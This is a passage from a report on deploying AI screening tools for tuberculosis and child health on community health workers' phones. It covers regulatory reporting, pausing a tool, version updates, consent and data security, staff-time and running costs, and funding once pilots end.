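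Some of these cases will need a report to the regulator. Rwanda FDA counts an incorrect output that delays care as an adverse event and allows ten calendar days to report a serious one. A phone that uploads monthly cannot reliably meet that deadline, so the worker needs a number to call to report the event. In India the licence holder has 15 days after learning of a suspected unexpected serious event. Whether a missed case is "unexpected" is arguable, because a tool approved with 90% sensitivity is expected to miss about one true case in ten.

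#### When to stop

The table above covers stopping a tool based on results from the sample, which is slow. A tool should be paused immediately after some findings, such as a device giving nearly everyone the same score or the reviewer tracing a death to a software fault. Someone other than the maker should have the authority to decide whether to pause it.

If the tool is stopped, workers return to the protocol, so they need to keep practising it. Whether to stop it also depends on what it is allowed to do. If it can cancel referrals, missed cases are a strong reason to stop. If it can only add referrals, stopping would mean missing the extra patients it finds, and the better reasons to stop are false reassurance or too many unnecessary journeys.

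### Updates that change scores

A new version can change who is flagged, as the INSIGHT CXR update did, even if it is more accurate overall. Before release, the programme should run both versions on the same stored recordings from people with known results and choose a new threshold if necessary.

Rwanda FDA requires approval before a maker changes the clinical algorithm, the type of input or how the output is interpreted. CDSCO requires approval for a version that affects safety or effectiveness, but only notification for bug fixes or retuning within a range the maker has already validated. A programme that moves its threshold, as the Manila team did twice, should first ask the maker whether the new value is within the approved range.

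Both regulators expect a plan for returning to an earlier version (a rollback). A rollback reaches offline phones as slowly as an update does. One solution is an expiry date in the app, after which the phone shows the protocol without a score until it reconnects.

Frequent updates create another problem, since a sample of 3,100 people applies only to the version they were tested with. If the programme has kept the recordings of everyone who had a confirming test, it can rescore them with each new version. Otherwise it has to start a new sample, and the tool may change again before that sample is complete.

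### Consent and data on shared phones

Keeping recordings helps with monitoring but increases the risk to privacy. A programme needs three permissions: to use the tool during the visit, to keep the recording for safety checks, and to use it to train future models. Refusing the second or third should not affect a patient's care. The worker also has to explain the random sample of unflagged patients, because a person who has just heard that the tool found nothing may wonder why they need a test. If many people refuse, the sample may no longer represent the unflagged group.

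Patients may doubt the technology too. Carnimeo's *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* (October 2026) reports on interviews with staff, patients and community leaders about the Manila screening programme. People who had been screened found the process convenient, but community members had mixed views on whether the new "high-tech" tools were reliable.

Keeping data on the phone matters in Kenya, where developers must show that data will stay in the country and that they will not share it with third parties. PATH describes a related dispute in Nigeria over a telephone hotline that uses a language model to advise health workers, where outside partners managed the cloud system that stored the conversations.

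A phone can be lost, stolen or borrowed. Each worker on a shared phone needs a separate login, and the app should lock itself after a few minutes, encrypt its records and keep photographs out of the phone's gallery. It should delete records from the phone once the central system confirms receipt. Remote deletion works only if the phone connects, so encryption is the only protection for records on a stolen phone that stays offline. Voice recordings need extra care because they can pick up relatives and neighbours who never gave consent.

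### Running costs after the device

Staff time is the best-measured running cost. *Personnel time requirements for mobile chest X-ray screening for TB* reports on the CHASE-TB trial in Uganda, where a research assistant spent 90 working days following one randomly chosen team member at a time and logging each task. The teams had a counsellor, an X-ray operator, a community health worker and sometimes a driver.

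Screening one person took 25 minutes of staff time, although the software usually returned its score within two minutes. A three-person team spent 65 hours of staff time for each positive Xpert test (uncertainty range 36 to 126), and a four-person team spent 80. To find 100 people with tuberculosis, a programme would need more than three full-time staff for a year.

More than a third of the time went to support tasks such as setting up, recruiting people and dealing with the laboratory. Community health workers spent over 60% of their active time on recruitment. A faster or more accurate model would barely change these tasks. The estimate leaves out financial costs, as well as waiting and breaks, which a programme also pays for, but it includes some research tasks and a skin test for tuberculosis infection that a simpler service might skip.

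Confirmatory tests are the next cost. At an assumed $8 per Xpert cartridge, the 7,217 valid tests in Sung and colleagues' study would cost about $58,000, and a monitoring sample of 3,100 would add $25,000, a large increase in the test budget. But if screening cost $20 a person, as in Lesotho and South Africa, the whole programme would cost more than $1 million, and the sample's cartridges would add only about 2%.

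No study gives a full budget for a learned model on community health workers' phones. The table gives an estimated budget for 200 workers who each see 16 children a month, or 38,400 visits a year. The price of phone credit is what Jarolimova and colleagues paid in Uganda. The other prices are assumptions that a programme should replace with its own.

| Item | Basis | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
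| Workers' extra time | 5 minutes a visit at $1 an hour | $3,200 |
| Supervision | A quarter of the time of 10 supervisors on $4,000 a year | $10,000 |
| Repairs and replacement | One phone in four, at $150 | $7,500 |
| Phone credit | $0.67 a month for each worker | $1,600 |
| Licence and software upkeep | $50 for each worker | $10,000 |
| Checks on unflagged children | 3,100 examinations at $5 | $15,500 |
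| Total | | $47,800 |

The total cost is about $1.25 a visit. Buying all 200 phones would be a one-time cost of $30,000, and running costs would exceed that within the first year. Halving the price of a phone would cut the yearly cost by less than a tenth.

Cutting supervision would be a risky way to save money. PATH reports that health workers in Nigeria could use the telephone hotline effectively only after structured training and with continuous supervision. Staff in the Manila interviews found their changed roles difficult at first and stressed the need for training and technical support. If the workers are unpaid, the first line of the budget disappears, but the volunteers still bear the cost. *Deploying Smartphone-Based Artificial Intelligence Interventions to Community Health Workers* (Hodges, Crissman and colleagues, 2025), a study of phone tools in Uganda, Rwanda and Nigeria, includes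 payment and training for the workers among its main recommendations.

### Who pays after the pilot

About two-thirds of the programmes in Miller's first mapping were still pilots, a stage usually funded by outside grants. A grant can easily cover phones, X-ray machines and a first licence. The costs of salaries, repairs and confirmatory tests continue after the grant ends, and the health ministry has to find the money or stop using the tool.

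Tuberculosis screening has more outside funding than most other uses. The Global Fund, which finances HIV, tuberculosis and malaria programmes, has paid for X-ray equipment and CAD software in many countries. Its grants normally run for three years, so the ministry still has to negotiate renewals. Tools for childhood pneumonia or pregnancy have no equally obvious funder.

PATH notes that many ministries lack the staff to judge AI tools and leave evaluation and purchasing to outside partners. When a partner leaves, the ministry may have a licence but no one who knows how the threshold was chosen. Before a pilot starts, the ministry should ask the maker for a price at national scale, the cost of each update, and the right to keep its own data if it changes supplier. It should also name the budget that will pay for the confirming tests, since without them it cannot know how many cases the tool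 misses.
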